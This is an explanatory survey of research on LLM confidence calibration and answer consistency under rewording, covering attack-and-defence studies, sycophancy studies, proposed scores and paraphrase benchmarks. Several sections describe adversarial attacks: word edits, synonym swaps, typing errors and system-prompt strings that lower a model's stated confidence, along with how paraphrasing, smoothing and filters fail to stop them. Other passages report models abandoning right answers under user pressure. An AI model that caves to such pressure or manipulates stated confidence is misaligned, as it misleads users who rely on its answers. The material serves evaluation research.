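Every attack in the paper is designed to lower confidence, but language models are often overconfident, so lowering it can bring it closer to their accuracy. Obadinma and Zhu report the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after two of the attacks on the larger models, in 24 combinations of attack, benchmark and way of asking for each model. ECE rose in 16 combinations and fell in 8 for GPT-4o, and rose in 10 and fell in 14 for Llama-3-70B. The average ECE changed little, rising from 0.190 to 0.205 for GPT-4o and staying at 0.230 for Llama-3-70B. The maximum miscalibration attack had a far larger effect on image classifiers.

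On StrategyQA, the attacks may have raised GPT-4o's accuracy. The questions are true-or-false, so a model that changes a wrong answer usually gives the right one. Judging from the percentages, when GPT-4o gave its confidence directly, word edits changed 47 of its 126 right answers and 53 of its 74 wrong ones. If every change was to the other option, accuracy rose from 63% to 66%. Average confidence fell from 88.6% to 82.5%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy would have narrowed, which is consistent with the fall in ECE from 0.259 to 0.178.

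A lower ECE doesn't rule out harm, because wrong answers may have moved above right ones in the confidence ranking. AUROC would show whether they had, but the paper doesn't report it. Obadinma and Zhu also didn't try to raise confidence, which a maximum miscalibration attack does for wrong answers. They note that there is less room to raise it when a model already states 90% or more.

Attacks aimed at a model's answers can hurt calibration more than attacks aimed at its stated confidence. The same paper tested the models on film reviews that other researchers had altered to cause wrong classifications. When Llama-3-8B was asked directly, its accuracy fell from 61.8% to 42.0% but its average confidence fell only from 74% to 71%, so its overconfidence grew from 12 points to 29. Obadinma and Zhu describe confidence as generally robust to these changes because it moved so little, but users who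 rely on it can't tell from a reply that the model has become less accurate.

Their test of deleting words from a question, starting with the most important, supports the same conclusion. Average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even after most of the words were gone. If a model's confidence is informative, it should fall sharply when the remaining words no longer show what the question is.

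### Whether the edited questions keep their meaning

The paper checks whether edited questions keep their meaning only by requiring an embedding similarity of at least 0.80 to the originals, and no human judged the edits. Chiang and Lee's tests suggest that this threshold is too low to rule out changes of meaning.

Deletions are the clearest difficulty because they can change a question's meaning. If the word-edit attack removes "first" from "Which network first broadcast *Seinfeld*?", any network that ever showed the programme becomes a possible answer. If it removes "*Seinfeld*", nobody can answer. In both cases, lower confidence is the right response and a changed answer isn't evidence of inconsistency. The attack skips common function words, which usually include "not". This prevents some reversals of meaning, but the attack can still delete names and conditions.

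The synonym attack deletes words only to rank them, so its final questions don't have this fault. However, it takes synonyms from WordNet, and these often match a different sense of the original word. Its results are better evidence than those for word edits, but an evaluator would still need people to read the questions on which confidence fell before treating 29% as a failure rate.

The similarity limit seems to matter more for typing errors than for synonym swaps. When Obadinma and Zhu halved it to 0.40 on MedMCQA, the synonym attack's average effect on Llama-3-8B grew by only 0.2 points. The effect of typing errors rose from about 5 points to 13.7, probably because the looser limit allowed questions that were much harder to read.

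### Defences

Obadinma and Zhu also found strings of text that, when added to the system prompt, lower a model's stated confidence on many different questions. They tested their defences only against these strings, so the results don't show how well the defences would work against synonyms or typing errors in a question.

One defence has another model paraphrase the system prompt before use, to try to break up the harmful text. This often did more damage than the attack. On MedMCQA, one attack string lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence by 0.9 points when the model was asked directly for its confidence, but after paraphrasing, the average was 34.5 points below its original level. Paraphrasing also lowered confidence when the prompt had not been attacked, by 20.8 points for GPT-3.5 on MedMCQA when the model gave a confidence figure for each step. The paraphrase may explain the confidence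 scale differently, which can itself change the confidence a model states.

A second defence makes five copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each and averages the resulting confidences. Its side effects on prompts without an attack were smaller for GPT-3.5, at 2 to 6 points, but it did not reliably restore the original confidence.

Filters are meant to reject suspicious prompts instead of repairing them. One filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. In eight of nine tests with the more natural-sounding strings, it caught fewer than half of the prompts that had lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence. GPT-4, used as a filter for GPT-3.5, caught at most 24% of adversarial prompts and wrongly flagged up to 19% of harmless ones.

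Changing how the model reports confidence didn't help much either. Obadinma and Zhu tried asking for confidence in a separate step and asking for phrases such as "very certain" instead of numbers, but both methods remained vulnerable to attacks of similar strength. A spelling corrector might undo many of the typing errors, but it could not restore a deleted word.

All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. It is unclear how well the attacks would work on current reasoning models. Such a model might notice and correct a typing error while it reasons, but a small change early in a long chain of reasoning could also lead it to a different conclusion.

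### Pressure from the user

A user can influence a model's stated confidence without searching for adversarial wording. When Obadinma and Zhu added "I'm 25% confident" to the question, GPT-3.5's average confidence when asked directly fell from 94.5% to 32.3%, while only 3.3% of its right answers changed. When it reasoned first, its confidence fell only to 72.6%. The model may have taken the sentence as an instruction or copied the number.

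A follow-up such as "Are you sure?" is a perturbation in the sense used here, because it doesn't change the right answer. Whether it should change the confidence depends on when users say it. Suppose a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, and users object to a share $a$ of wrong answers and a share $b$ of right ones. After an objection, the probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{b}{a}$$

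If users object to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, an objection should lower a model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6. But a test that challenges every answer challenges right and wrong ones equally often, so the challenge carries no information and the confidence should stay at 0.9. A model that responds sensibly to real users could therefore look underconfident in the test.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) uses this kind of challenge, prompting the model to rethink its answer whether or not it was right. Its "bad flip rate" is the share of initially right answers that the model then abandons. A model that never changes its answers gets a perfect score of zero, so an evaluator also needs to measure the share of wrong answers that the model corrects.

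The wording of the challenge also matters. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) repeats the user's preferred answer three times in a row and, in some conditions, adds a claim of expertise, such as twenty years of formal study. Such a claim, if true, gives the model more reason to reconsider than repetition alone. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) includes a neutral control, "Please double-check your answer", to separate the effect of pressure from that of a second attempt.

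Models tend to change their answers under pressure more often when they were initially uncertain. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measured uncertainty as the entropy of a model's initial answers. On economics questions from MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer about 10% of the time when it had been certain, and Qwen 2.5 32B about 25%. Both rates approached 100% as entropy neared 2 bits. The much newer GPT-5.4 showed a strong trend on business questions and a weaker one on medical diagnosis. A few models, including Olmo 3.1 32B, rarely changed their answers on some datasets, no matter how uncertain they were.

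Part of this trend would appear without any pressure. A model that splits its answers evenly between four options has an entropy of 2 bits. If asked again, it would give a different answer 75% of the time and the user's preferred answer 25% of the time. Switches made when the model was certain are better evidence that pressure has an effect, because repeating the question should produce almost none.

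*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compared how a model responded to neutral and opposing advice. When the advice was neutral and the model's first answer was hidden from it, the rate at which it changed its mind was nearly linear in its initial confidence ($R^2=0.93$). With opposing advice, the relationship was no longer linear, so initial confidence is a less straightforward guide to whether a model will keep its answer after criticism than after neutral advice.

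These studies mostly track changes of answer. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) also uses "Are you sure?", but it records how far the advice itself moves on a scale from "Yes" to "No". *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) gives more direct evidence on stated confidence, because models rated their confidence from 0 to 5 during several rounds of persuasion. When a model eventually changed its answer, its confidence had usually been falling over the preceding rounds, while confidence stayed high in models that kept their answer to the end.

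Asking for the rating may have affected the outcome. In 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, models were more easily persuaded to change their answers when they also had to state their confidence. That count alone is weak evidence, since 18 coin tosses would produce at least 12 heads about 12% of the time. But some of the changes were large, with robustness falling by 49 percentage points under one form of persuasion, and a few were in the opposite direction. An evaluator can check for this effect by running the same conversations with and without the request for confidence.

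## Measuring calibration and consistency together

A change of wording can alter a model's answer, its confidence or both. An evaluator who measures calibration on one set of prompts and consistency on another can't tell whether the answers that change are the ones the model was sure of. If they are, a confidence cut-off won't filter them out. Xia and colleagues proposed three scores for how confidence behaves when the wording changes, and tested the scores on 10 ways of obtaining confidence, 11 language models and four question-answering datasets.

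### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

Robustness to prompt changes (P-RB) measures how much confidence moves when the instructions change but the answer doesn't. Xia and colleagues put each question after ten different instructions, such as "Answer the question with minimal words", without rewording the question itself. The model always gave its most probable answer. Let $c_{im}$ be the confidence in the answer to question $i$ under instruction $m$. Let $I_i$ be the instructions under which the answer means the same as it does under the default instruction. With SD for the standard deviation,

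$$\text{P-RB}=1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{SD}\bigl(\{c_{im}: m\in I_i\}\bigr)$$

The other two scores keep the instruction fixed and vary the answer. The model answers each question ten times with some randomness, and GPT-4o sorts the ten answers into groups that mean the same. Let $L_i$ be the confidences in the largest group and $S_i$ those in the smallest. Stability across equivalent answers (A-STB) is

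$$\text{A-STB}=1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{SD}(L_i)$$

Sensitivity to different answers (A-SST) compares distances between the groups with distances inside the largest one. If $D(A,B)$ is the average of $|a-b|$ over all pairs with $a$ from $A$ and $b$ from $B$,

$$\text{A-SST}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|D(L_i,S_i)-D(L_i,L_i)\bigr|$$

Suppose eight of the ten answers to the *Seinfeld* question name NBC, each with a confidence of 0.9, and two name ABC with a confidence of 0.3. Stability is 1 because the confidence in NBC is always the same, and sensitivity is 0.6. If the two ABC answers also had a confidence of 0.9, stability would still be 1 but sensitivity would be 0.

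None of the three scores requires an answer key, which helps when right answers are hard to check, but all three depend on GPT-4o's grouping. In a check of 200 cases, two people approved 97.5% and 96.5% of its groupings, and GPT-5.5 approved 90.5%.

The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, so P-RB and A-STB run from 0.5 to 1. In one example from Xia and colleagues, a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model gave the same answer to a question about the element with the symbol Ti under all ten instructions, but stated a confidence of 1 five times and 0 five times. The P-RB for that question was 0.50, the lowest possible. An average score of 0.99 could mean that confidence always shifts slightly, or that it swings between 0 and 1 on 2% of questions and never moves on the rest.

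### Confidence that ignores the answer

In a simulation on 100,000 artificial questions, Xia and colleagues showed what sensitivity adds to ECE (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) and AUROC (how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones).

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC | A-STB | A-SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong ones | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
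| The question's chance of success | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 or 1 at random, with 1 more likely on easier questions | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Only the sensitivity of 0 shows that the source in the second row would give NBC and ABC the same confidence.

The random source's confidence doesn't depend on the answer either, but its sensitivity is 0.18. The formula takes an absolute value, so chance differences in either direction count as sensitivity. $D(L_i,L_i)$ also includes each answer's zero distance from itself, which understates the distances within the group. Sensitivity therefore has a noise floor, which is higher for methods with unstable confidence. Noise probably explains little of the best results on real models, because the methods that produced them had average standard deviations of about 0.03 to 0.11 within a group, compared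 with 0.28 for the random source.

### Results for ten methods

The table shows averages across the models on PopQA, the dataset where they were least accurate. Each model answered 1,000 test questions per dataset.

| Method | What it uses | ECE | AUROC | P-RB | A-STB | A-SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | Token probabilities, adjusted for length | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
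| Platt scaling | Sequence likelihood, rescaled to fit earlier results | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Boosted probability | Token probabilities, allowing for dominant tokens | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| P(True) | The model's judgement of its own answer | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | The number the model writes | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Calib1 | A second model that reads the question and answer | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
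| Attention score | One statistic of the model's attention patterns | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Hidden score | One statistic of the model's internal states | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| SAPLMA | A probe on the internal state at the end of the answer | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| P(IK) | A probe on the internal state at the end of the question | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

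P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a real counterpart of the simulated source that uses only difficulty. Its prediction is made before the model answers, so its sensitivity must be zero. Even so, it had the best average ranking across all the scores and datasets. It can help decide whether to ask the model a question, but it can't help choose between two answers.

Stated confidence was very steady but very badly calibrated. Steadiness is easy to achieve, since a model that wrote 0.95 after every answer would score 1 for both robustness and stability. P(True) was the most sensitive method on three of the four datasets, and SAPLMA was the most sensitive on the fourth. Xia and colleagues suggest that methods respond more to a change of answer when they use information from the answer itself.

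That information can also make confidence unstable. When asked which lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered "Concave lens" in some samples and "Concave" in others. SAPLMA gave "Concave lens" a confidence of 0.07 and "Concave" a confidence of 1.00. Its probe uses the state at the last token, and the two answers end in different words.

Stability and sensitivity had a rank correlation of −0.80 across models and methods, so a method that does well on one usually does badly on the other. Xia and colleagues describe their scores as complementary. The scores do add something to the usual measures, since the correlation between sensitivity and AUROC was only 0.26. But the correlation between stability and sensitivity is larger in magnitude than the one between ECE and the Brier score (0.64).

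### How to read a sensitivity score

Sensitivity depends on how widely a method spreads its confidence. Platt scaling converts sequence likelihood to a new scale without changing the order of the answers, so the two methods separate right answers from wrong ones equally well and have the same AUROC on every dataset. On PopQA, the conversion narrowed the spread of confidence, which lowered sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.04 and raised robustness from 0.95 to 0.99.

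A model can also score high when its confidence changes in the wrong direction. In the lens example, the model stated a confidence of 1 in the wrong answer, "Convex", and 0 in both versions of the right answer, yet it scored 1.00 for both stability and sensitivity. An evaluator also needs AUROC to notice this. On average, some of the change in confidence does follow correctness. P(True) had a sensitivity of 0.35 when one of the two groups was right and the other wrong, and 0.23 when both were right or both wrong. For stated confidence, the figures were almost equal, at 0.09 and 0.08.

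Using real answers also lowers the best possible sensitivity score. If a model answers a question with ABC and CBS, and both are wrong, both should get low confidence, so a perfect method would show no sensitivity on that question. This couldn't happen in the simulation, which treated all wrong answers to a question as having the same meaning. Low sensitivity on PopQA may partly reflect how often the models were wrong. The comparison between P(True) and stated confidence is safer, because both were tested on the same questions.

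### Model size and the request for confidence

Larger models did slightly better on the three new scores, but the trend varied with the method and the model family. For stated confidence, larger models generally scored better on robustness and stability, but size had no consistent effect on sensitivity. The open models ranged from 7 to 123 billion parameters, and the only reasoning models were two from Mistral with 8 and 14 billion. Those two behaved much like the others, but short factual questions need little reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about how current reasoning models behave on hard problems.

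Stated confidence varied more with the wording of the request for confidence than with the wording of the instruction to answer. Xia and colleagues asked for confidence in seven ways, including different scales, the words "probability" and "certainty", and a list of phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost certain". The average robustness of stated confidence was 0.913 across these requests and 0.986 across the instructions to answer. The standard deviation of confidence was about six times as large across the requests. Models with up to 32 billion parameters had the most trouble, especially when they had to pick a phrase from a multiple-choice list. An evaluator who compares wordings of a question should therefore ask for confidence in the same words each time.

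### Choosing a method

No method was best on every score, so the advice from Xia and colleagues depends on the application:

- A system that answers the public and declines when unsure needs robustness. Otherwise a small edit to its prompt changes which questions it declines.
- A system that generates several answers and picks one needs stability and sensitivity, because it has to compare the answers with each other.
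- A cheap model that passes doubtful answers to a stronger one mainly needs sensitivity.
- Several models that work out an answer together need all three properties.
- If the prompt never changes and the answers vary little, the usual calibration scores are enough.

By these criteria, P(True) is a reasonable choice for comparing candidate answers. But its ECE was between 0.15 and 0.35, so a developer would have to recalibrate it before treating its output as a probability.

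### Why sampling-based confidence does not fit

Xia and colleagues left out methods that ask a model the same question many times and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence. Their scores compare confidence across repeated samples, so the same samples would have to be used both to calculate the confidence and to test it.

Suppose a model answers NBC in eight of ten samples and ABC in two, which gives confidences of 0.8 and 0.2. Every NBC answer gets the same confidence by definition, so stability is always 1. Sensitivity is 0.6, which only reflects how the samples split. With an even split, both answers would get 0.5 and sensitivity would be 0. Xia and colleagues mention this case to show that sampling has no natural advantage on their scores, though equal confidence may be reasonable when a model is equally likely to give either answer.

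Sampling-based confidence still works with ECE, AUROC and the protocol below if the evaluator draws fresh samples for each wording. At 20 samples per wording, ten wordings take 200 calls per question.

### A joint protocol

P-RB leaves out every instruction that changed the answer. On PopQA, the ten instructions gave the same answer as the default 64% of the time. The ten include the default itself, which always matches, so the other nine changed the answer about 40% of the time. They changed it 34% of the time on Natural Questions, 16% on SciQ and 14% on TriviaQA. Switching from NBC with 0.9 confidence to ABC with 0.9 confidence would not lower a model's P-RB score, although this is the most harmful kind of change.

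An evaluator can include these cases by recording the answer, confidence and grade for every wording in each set, then calculating four measures from that record.

| Measure | Calculation | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ECE on the original wording | Use only the benchmark's own wording | A figure comparable with published scores |
| ECE on each wording | Calculate ECE separately for each style of paraphrase | Whether calibration depends on the phrasing |
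| ECE on the worst wording | For each question, keep the wording with the largest gap between confidence and outcome | The result for users who happen on the worst phrasing |
| Confident contradictions | Count pairs of wordings with incompatible answers, both above a high cut-off | Changed answers that a confidence cut-off would miss |

Each style needs its own score because errors can cancel in a combined one. If a model always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 60% of the time on formal wordings and 80% on casual ones, its ECE is 0.1 for each style, but its combined ECE is 0 when there are equal numbers of both.

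### Why a worst-wording score needs a baseline

Suppose a model has an independent 0.8 chance of being right on each of five wordings of a question and always states a confidence of 0.8. It is perfectly calibrated on every wording. But if a question counts as right only when all five answers are right, accuracy is $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$ and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.47. The gap grows with the number of wordings.

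| Wordings per question | Share right in every wording | Gap from a confidence of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.69 |

A second model also has a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, but it answers the same questions correctly in every wording. Its worst-wording gap is therefore 0 however many wordings the evaluator uses. The two models are equally well calibrated, and their worst-wording scores differ only because the second is more consistent.

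When confidence is constant, the two effects can be separated exactly. If $\bar c$ is the confidence, $a$ the average accuracy over the wordings and $s$ the strict accuracy (the share of questions right in every wording), then

$$\bar c-s=(\bar c-a)+(a-s)$$

The first bracket is ordinary overconfidence and the second is inconsistency, which can be large. Faghih and colleagues did not record confidence, but they found that GPT-4.1's strict accuracy on TruthfulQA was 15 points below its average accuracy. Even if its confidence had always equalled its average accuracy, a test that used the worst wording of each question would have made it look 15 points overconfident.

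Random variation can produce the same effect without any rewording, as it did in the worst-tail scores of Zhang and colleagues. Running the original wording five times and applying the same rule shows how much of the effect is random. Suppose the model with an average accuracy of 0.80 gets a fraction 0.60 of questions right in all five repeats and 0.33 right in all five wordings. Random variation then accounts for 0.20 of the 0.47 gap between 0.80 and 0.33, and rewording (or faulty paraphrases) accounts for the other 0.27.

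If confidence varies between wordings, selecting the worst wording of each question also affects the measured confidence. When the model answers every wording of a question correctly, the worst wording is the one with the lowest confidence. The model can then look underconfident on these questions even if its average confidence is accurate.

### How many confident contradictions are too many

If a model confidently gives contradictory answers to two paraphrases of a question, at least one answer is wrong, but this doesn't prove the model is miscalibrated. A calibrated model is wrong on 10% of the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence, and some of those errors will contradict a correct answer to another paraphrase. Looking only at pairs that disagree selects for these errors.

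Calibration limits how many pairs of confident answers can contradict each other. Suppose an evaluator asks 1,000 questions in two wordings, and for each wording a model gives 600 answers with a confidence of at least 0.9. If the model is calibrated, at most about 60 of the confident answers for each wording are wrong. At least one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong, so there can be at most about 120 contradictions. If the evaluator finds 200, the model must be overconfident on at least one of the wordings. In general, the limit is the sum of $1-c$ over all the confident answers for both wordings, where $c$ is the confidence.

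A number of contradictions below the limit is compatible with perfect calibration, but those contradictions still matter to anyone who acts on confident answers. Using more paraphrases per question creates more pairs of answers that could disagree, so the share of pairs that contradict each other is easier to compare between studies than the share of questions with at least one contradiction.

### Studies that report both properties

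Several recent studies measure calibration and some form of consistency on the same models, but they define these differently. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) measures how often a model picks the same verbal description of a risk across ten runs of the same prompt, so its consistency score measures random variation, not the effect of wording. Its calibration score counts how often a model's choice of words contradicts the order implied by its usage elsewhere. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) is closer to the joint protocol. It plots confidence against accuracy and measures how well the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options correlate between original questions and paraphrases.

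*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) asked models about cause and effect using five prompt styles, and no style gave the best calibration in every case. Asking Gemma-4-E4B to reason step by step lowered the ECE of its stated confidence on three datasets but did not consistently improve AUROC. The model's confidence moved closer to its overall accuracy without consistently getting better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so an evaluator should calculate both ECE and AUROC for each wording.

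*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) comes closest to the protocol. Karmakar and Chatterjee gave small open models the same 500 examples from each of five benchmarks in five prompt variants, and recorded accuracy and two kinds of confidence each time. The table gives results for their five main models on MMLU-Pro, which has ten answer options per question. Accuracy and ECE are averages over two or three variants, and the spread is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy across four variants.

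| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence | Spread of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 | 0.156 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 | 0.188 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 | 0.106 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 | 0.064 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 | 0.014 |

Mistral-7B had the steadiest accuracy across the prompt variants and the second-worst calibration of stated confidence. Its accuracy varied by 1.4 points, which is within chance for 500 questions, but its individual answers may have changed much more often. One variant also added three worked examples to the prompt, so the variants differed in more than wording.

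Mistral-7B often failed to give a readable number when they asked for its confidence. On SST-2, a test of judging film reviews, only 0.2% of its replies to one wording contained a usable figure. For the other wordings, that share ranged from 29% to 100% across the benchmarks. ECE scores for different wordings may therefore be based on different questions, and a fair comparison uses only the questions that have a confidence figure for every wording.

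The definition of token confidence can also make wording appear to affect calibration. One definition uses the probability of the chosen letter, and another divides that by the total probability of all the valid letters. If a wording leads a model to start its reply with a word instead of a letter, confidence drops sharply under the first definition, however strongly the model favors one answer over the others. Across 125 combinations of model, benchmark and variant, the two definitions gave ECEs that differed by 0.149 on average. The average difference was 0.085 when the instruction came before the question and 0.247 with worked examples. The largest difference was for Mistral-7B, whose ECE was 0.891 by one definition and 0.066 by the other.

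The main evidence for newer models comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents, using tools to complete tasks from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research and reasoning tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Each agent attempted every task five times and also received five paraphrases of it. Afterwards, it rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

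Over two years, calibration improved noticeably in newer models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, but consistency between repeated runs stayed low. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1. With five runs, an agent that succeeded half the time at random would average 0.2, so even a low score can overstate consistency. AUROC, which measures how well a model tells its successes from its failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

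The τ-bench results cover only 26 tasks, because Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 others with faults such as wrong answer keys. Calibration was among the scores that improved most when they removed these tasks, as expected, since wrong answer keys make models look more overconfident than they are.

The study's paraphrase score is accuracy on the paraphrased tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Because it compares overall accuracy, gains on some tasks can hide losses on others. Scores differed widely between models and improved modestly in the latest ones. The study reports calibration separately, so it doesn't show whether an agent becomes less confident when a paraphrase makes it fail.

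## Choosing a benchmark and reading its scores

Most paraphrase benchmarks record only the model's answers, so evaluators who also want to measure calibration have few to choose from. Some benchmarks reword the question, as a user might, while others reword the developer's instructions around it.

### From attacks to ordinary rewording

Early benchmarks relied on adversarial search. AdvGLUE (2021) applied 14 attack methods to GLUE, a standard set of English-language tasks. It reports that about 90% of the examples from automatic attacks were judged invalid after human checks, because the changes either altered the meaning or misled the checkers too. PromptBench (2023) instead attacked the instructions by changing characters, words or whole sentences, and word-level changes reduced performance the most.

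Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) point out in *SCORE* that attacks like these can be unrealistic and can change the meaning considerably. Their benchmark, also called SCORE, uses ten ordinary prompts not designed to cause errors. Several later tests also use ordinary rewording. In *RCScore*, Jang, Ahn and Shin rewrote benchmark problems in several instruction styles and found that style could shift accuracy by up to 16.7 percentage points. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports results by type of change. Word-level changes lowered scores in the Gemma, Mistral and Phi families, and padding the prompt was especially harmful to Gemma and Mistral. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) compared synonym swaps with changes of sentence structure.

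The table compares the main options.

| Study | What it rewords | Main scores | Records confidence | Newest or largest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nalbandyan and colleagues | Instructions | Accuracy range, pairwise agreement | No | Llama 3.1 405B |
| *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* | Questions | Accuracy, number of different answers | No | Mistral Large (November 2024) |
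| *RoParQ* | Questions | Accuracy, XParaCon | No | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 30B |
| Kostić and colleagues | Questions and answer options | Change in accuracy, change in ranking | No | GPT-5-mini, Qwen3 235B |
| Faghih and colleagues | Questions | Strict accuracy, mismatch rate | No | GPT-5.4-Mini |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee | Instructions | Accuracy spread, ECE | Yes | Open models up to 8 billion parameters |
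| Xia and colleagues | Instructions | Robustness, stability, sensitivity | Yes | Open models up to 123 billion parameters |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Agent tasks | Accuracy ratio, calibration | Yes | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 |

A developer who keeps the instructions fixed but can't control what users type should choose a test that rewords questions. Tests that reword instructions are more useful to a developer who expects to revise them. Anyone who plans to act on a confidence score needs one of the last three tests, or must add a request for confidence to one of the others.

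Most published scores are for models that have since been replaced, so an evaluator will usually need to rerun the test. SCORE is part of a widely used open-source evaluation package, and the reworded questions from *RoParQ* and from Kostić and colleagues are public. Later models may be trained on those questions, so new paraphrases are safer.

### What SCORE adds to accuracy

Nalbandyan and colleagues tested nine open models from 2024 on MMLU-Pro, MATH and AGIEval, a collection of human exam questions. They varied the prompt, then the order of the answer options, and then the random seed while keeping the prompt and options fixed. Their consistency rate is the proportion of pairs of final answers that agree.

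The abstract of *SCORE* says that paraphrasing prompts changes MMLU-Pro accuracy by up to 10%, but the results section gives a range of 1.3 to 15.2 points. Both that range and the 1.5 to 10.6 points for AGIEval exclude a prompt with the instruction to reply "with only a single letter", which sharply lowered every model's accuracy. Nalbandyan and colleagues don't explain the drop, but it probably happened because the instruction stops a model from working through the problem in writing. Only some of the other prompts encouraged step-by-step reasoning, so the remaining spread may also reflect how much a model reasoned, as well as how it responded to different wording.

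The runs with a fixed prompt give a rough noise floor. On MATH, the highest consistency rate was 74.6% across random seeds and 69.8% across prompts, so much of the disagreement would probably occur without any rewording. The comparison is approximate because the two figures may belong to different models and the tests may have used different temperatures. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy varied by 2.3 points between seeds, but it gave the same answer in all five runs on only 37.9% of questions.

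The option-order test puts every correct answer in position A in one run, position B in the next, and so on. A model that favours A will do well in the first run and worse in the others. Llama-3.1 405B and 70B could score almost the same on MMLU-Pro (70.5% and 69.5%) or 12 points apart (75% and 63%), depending on the order. A real exam mixes the positions, so these differences are larger than a user would normally see, but they make a position preference easy to detect.

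### RoParQ and the XParaCon score

*RoParQ* contains multiple-choice questions in three wordings: the original, a paraphrase by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model answers each wording with the options in eight different orders, so its accuracy on that wording is the share of the eight it gets right. If $a_{i1}$, $a_{i2}$ and $a_{i3}$ are the accuracies on the three wordings of question $i$, and SD is the standard deviation,

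$$\text{XParaCon}=-\log_2\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{SD}(a_{i1},a_{i2},a_{i3})\right)$$

A mean deviation of 0.125 gives a score of 3, and each further point halves the deviation, so a score of 4 means 0.0625. A model whose accuracy never varied between wordings would have no finite score.

XParaCon doesn't measure whether the answers are right. In mathematics, Mistral-7B scored 2.73 with 34% accuracy, while Llama-3.1-8B scored only 1.92 with 74% accuracy. A model that picked options at random would score about 3, because its accuracy on every wording would stay close to chance. A score near 3 is therefore a good sign only if accuracy is well above chance.

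The choice of questions also affects the scores. *RoParQ* uses Llama-3.1-8B as a judge and keeps a question only if Llama is right in all eight orders for one or two of the three wordings. The paper describes this rule as selecting for "inconsistent confidence", but the rule does not use probabilities. It kept about a third of the candidate questions, all ones on which Llama was unstable, so Llama's own score is low by design. The rule is also more likely to keep questions with faulty paraphrases. If 4% of the candidates had a faulty paraphrase and the rule kept all of them, they would make up about 12% of the benchmark.

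Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in both subjects, with 3.43 for general knowledge and 5.16 for mathematics. It may have had an advantage because it wrote one of the two paraphrases.

*RoParQ* also tests whether training can improve consistency. It trains three small models to restate each question, write a paraphrase and check that they would choose the same option for both. The table gives their results before and after training.

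| Model and subject | Accuracy | XParaCon | Mean deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 0.781 → 0.798 | 2.19 → 2.63 | 0.220 → 0.162 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 0.738 → 0.685 | 1.92 → 2.32 | 0.264 → 0.201 |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 0.697 → 0.735 | 2.66 → 2.85 | 0.158 → 0.138 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.344 → 0.405 | 2.73 → 2.62 | 0.151 → 0.163 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 0.802 → 0.821 | 2.85 → 2.92 | 0.139 → 0.132 |
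| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 0.942 → 0.951 | 4.49 → 4.86 | 0.045 → 0.035 |

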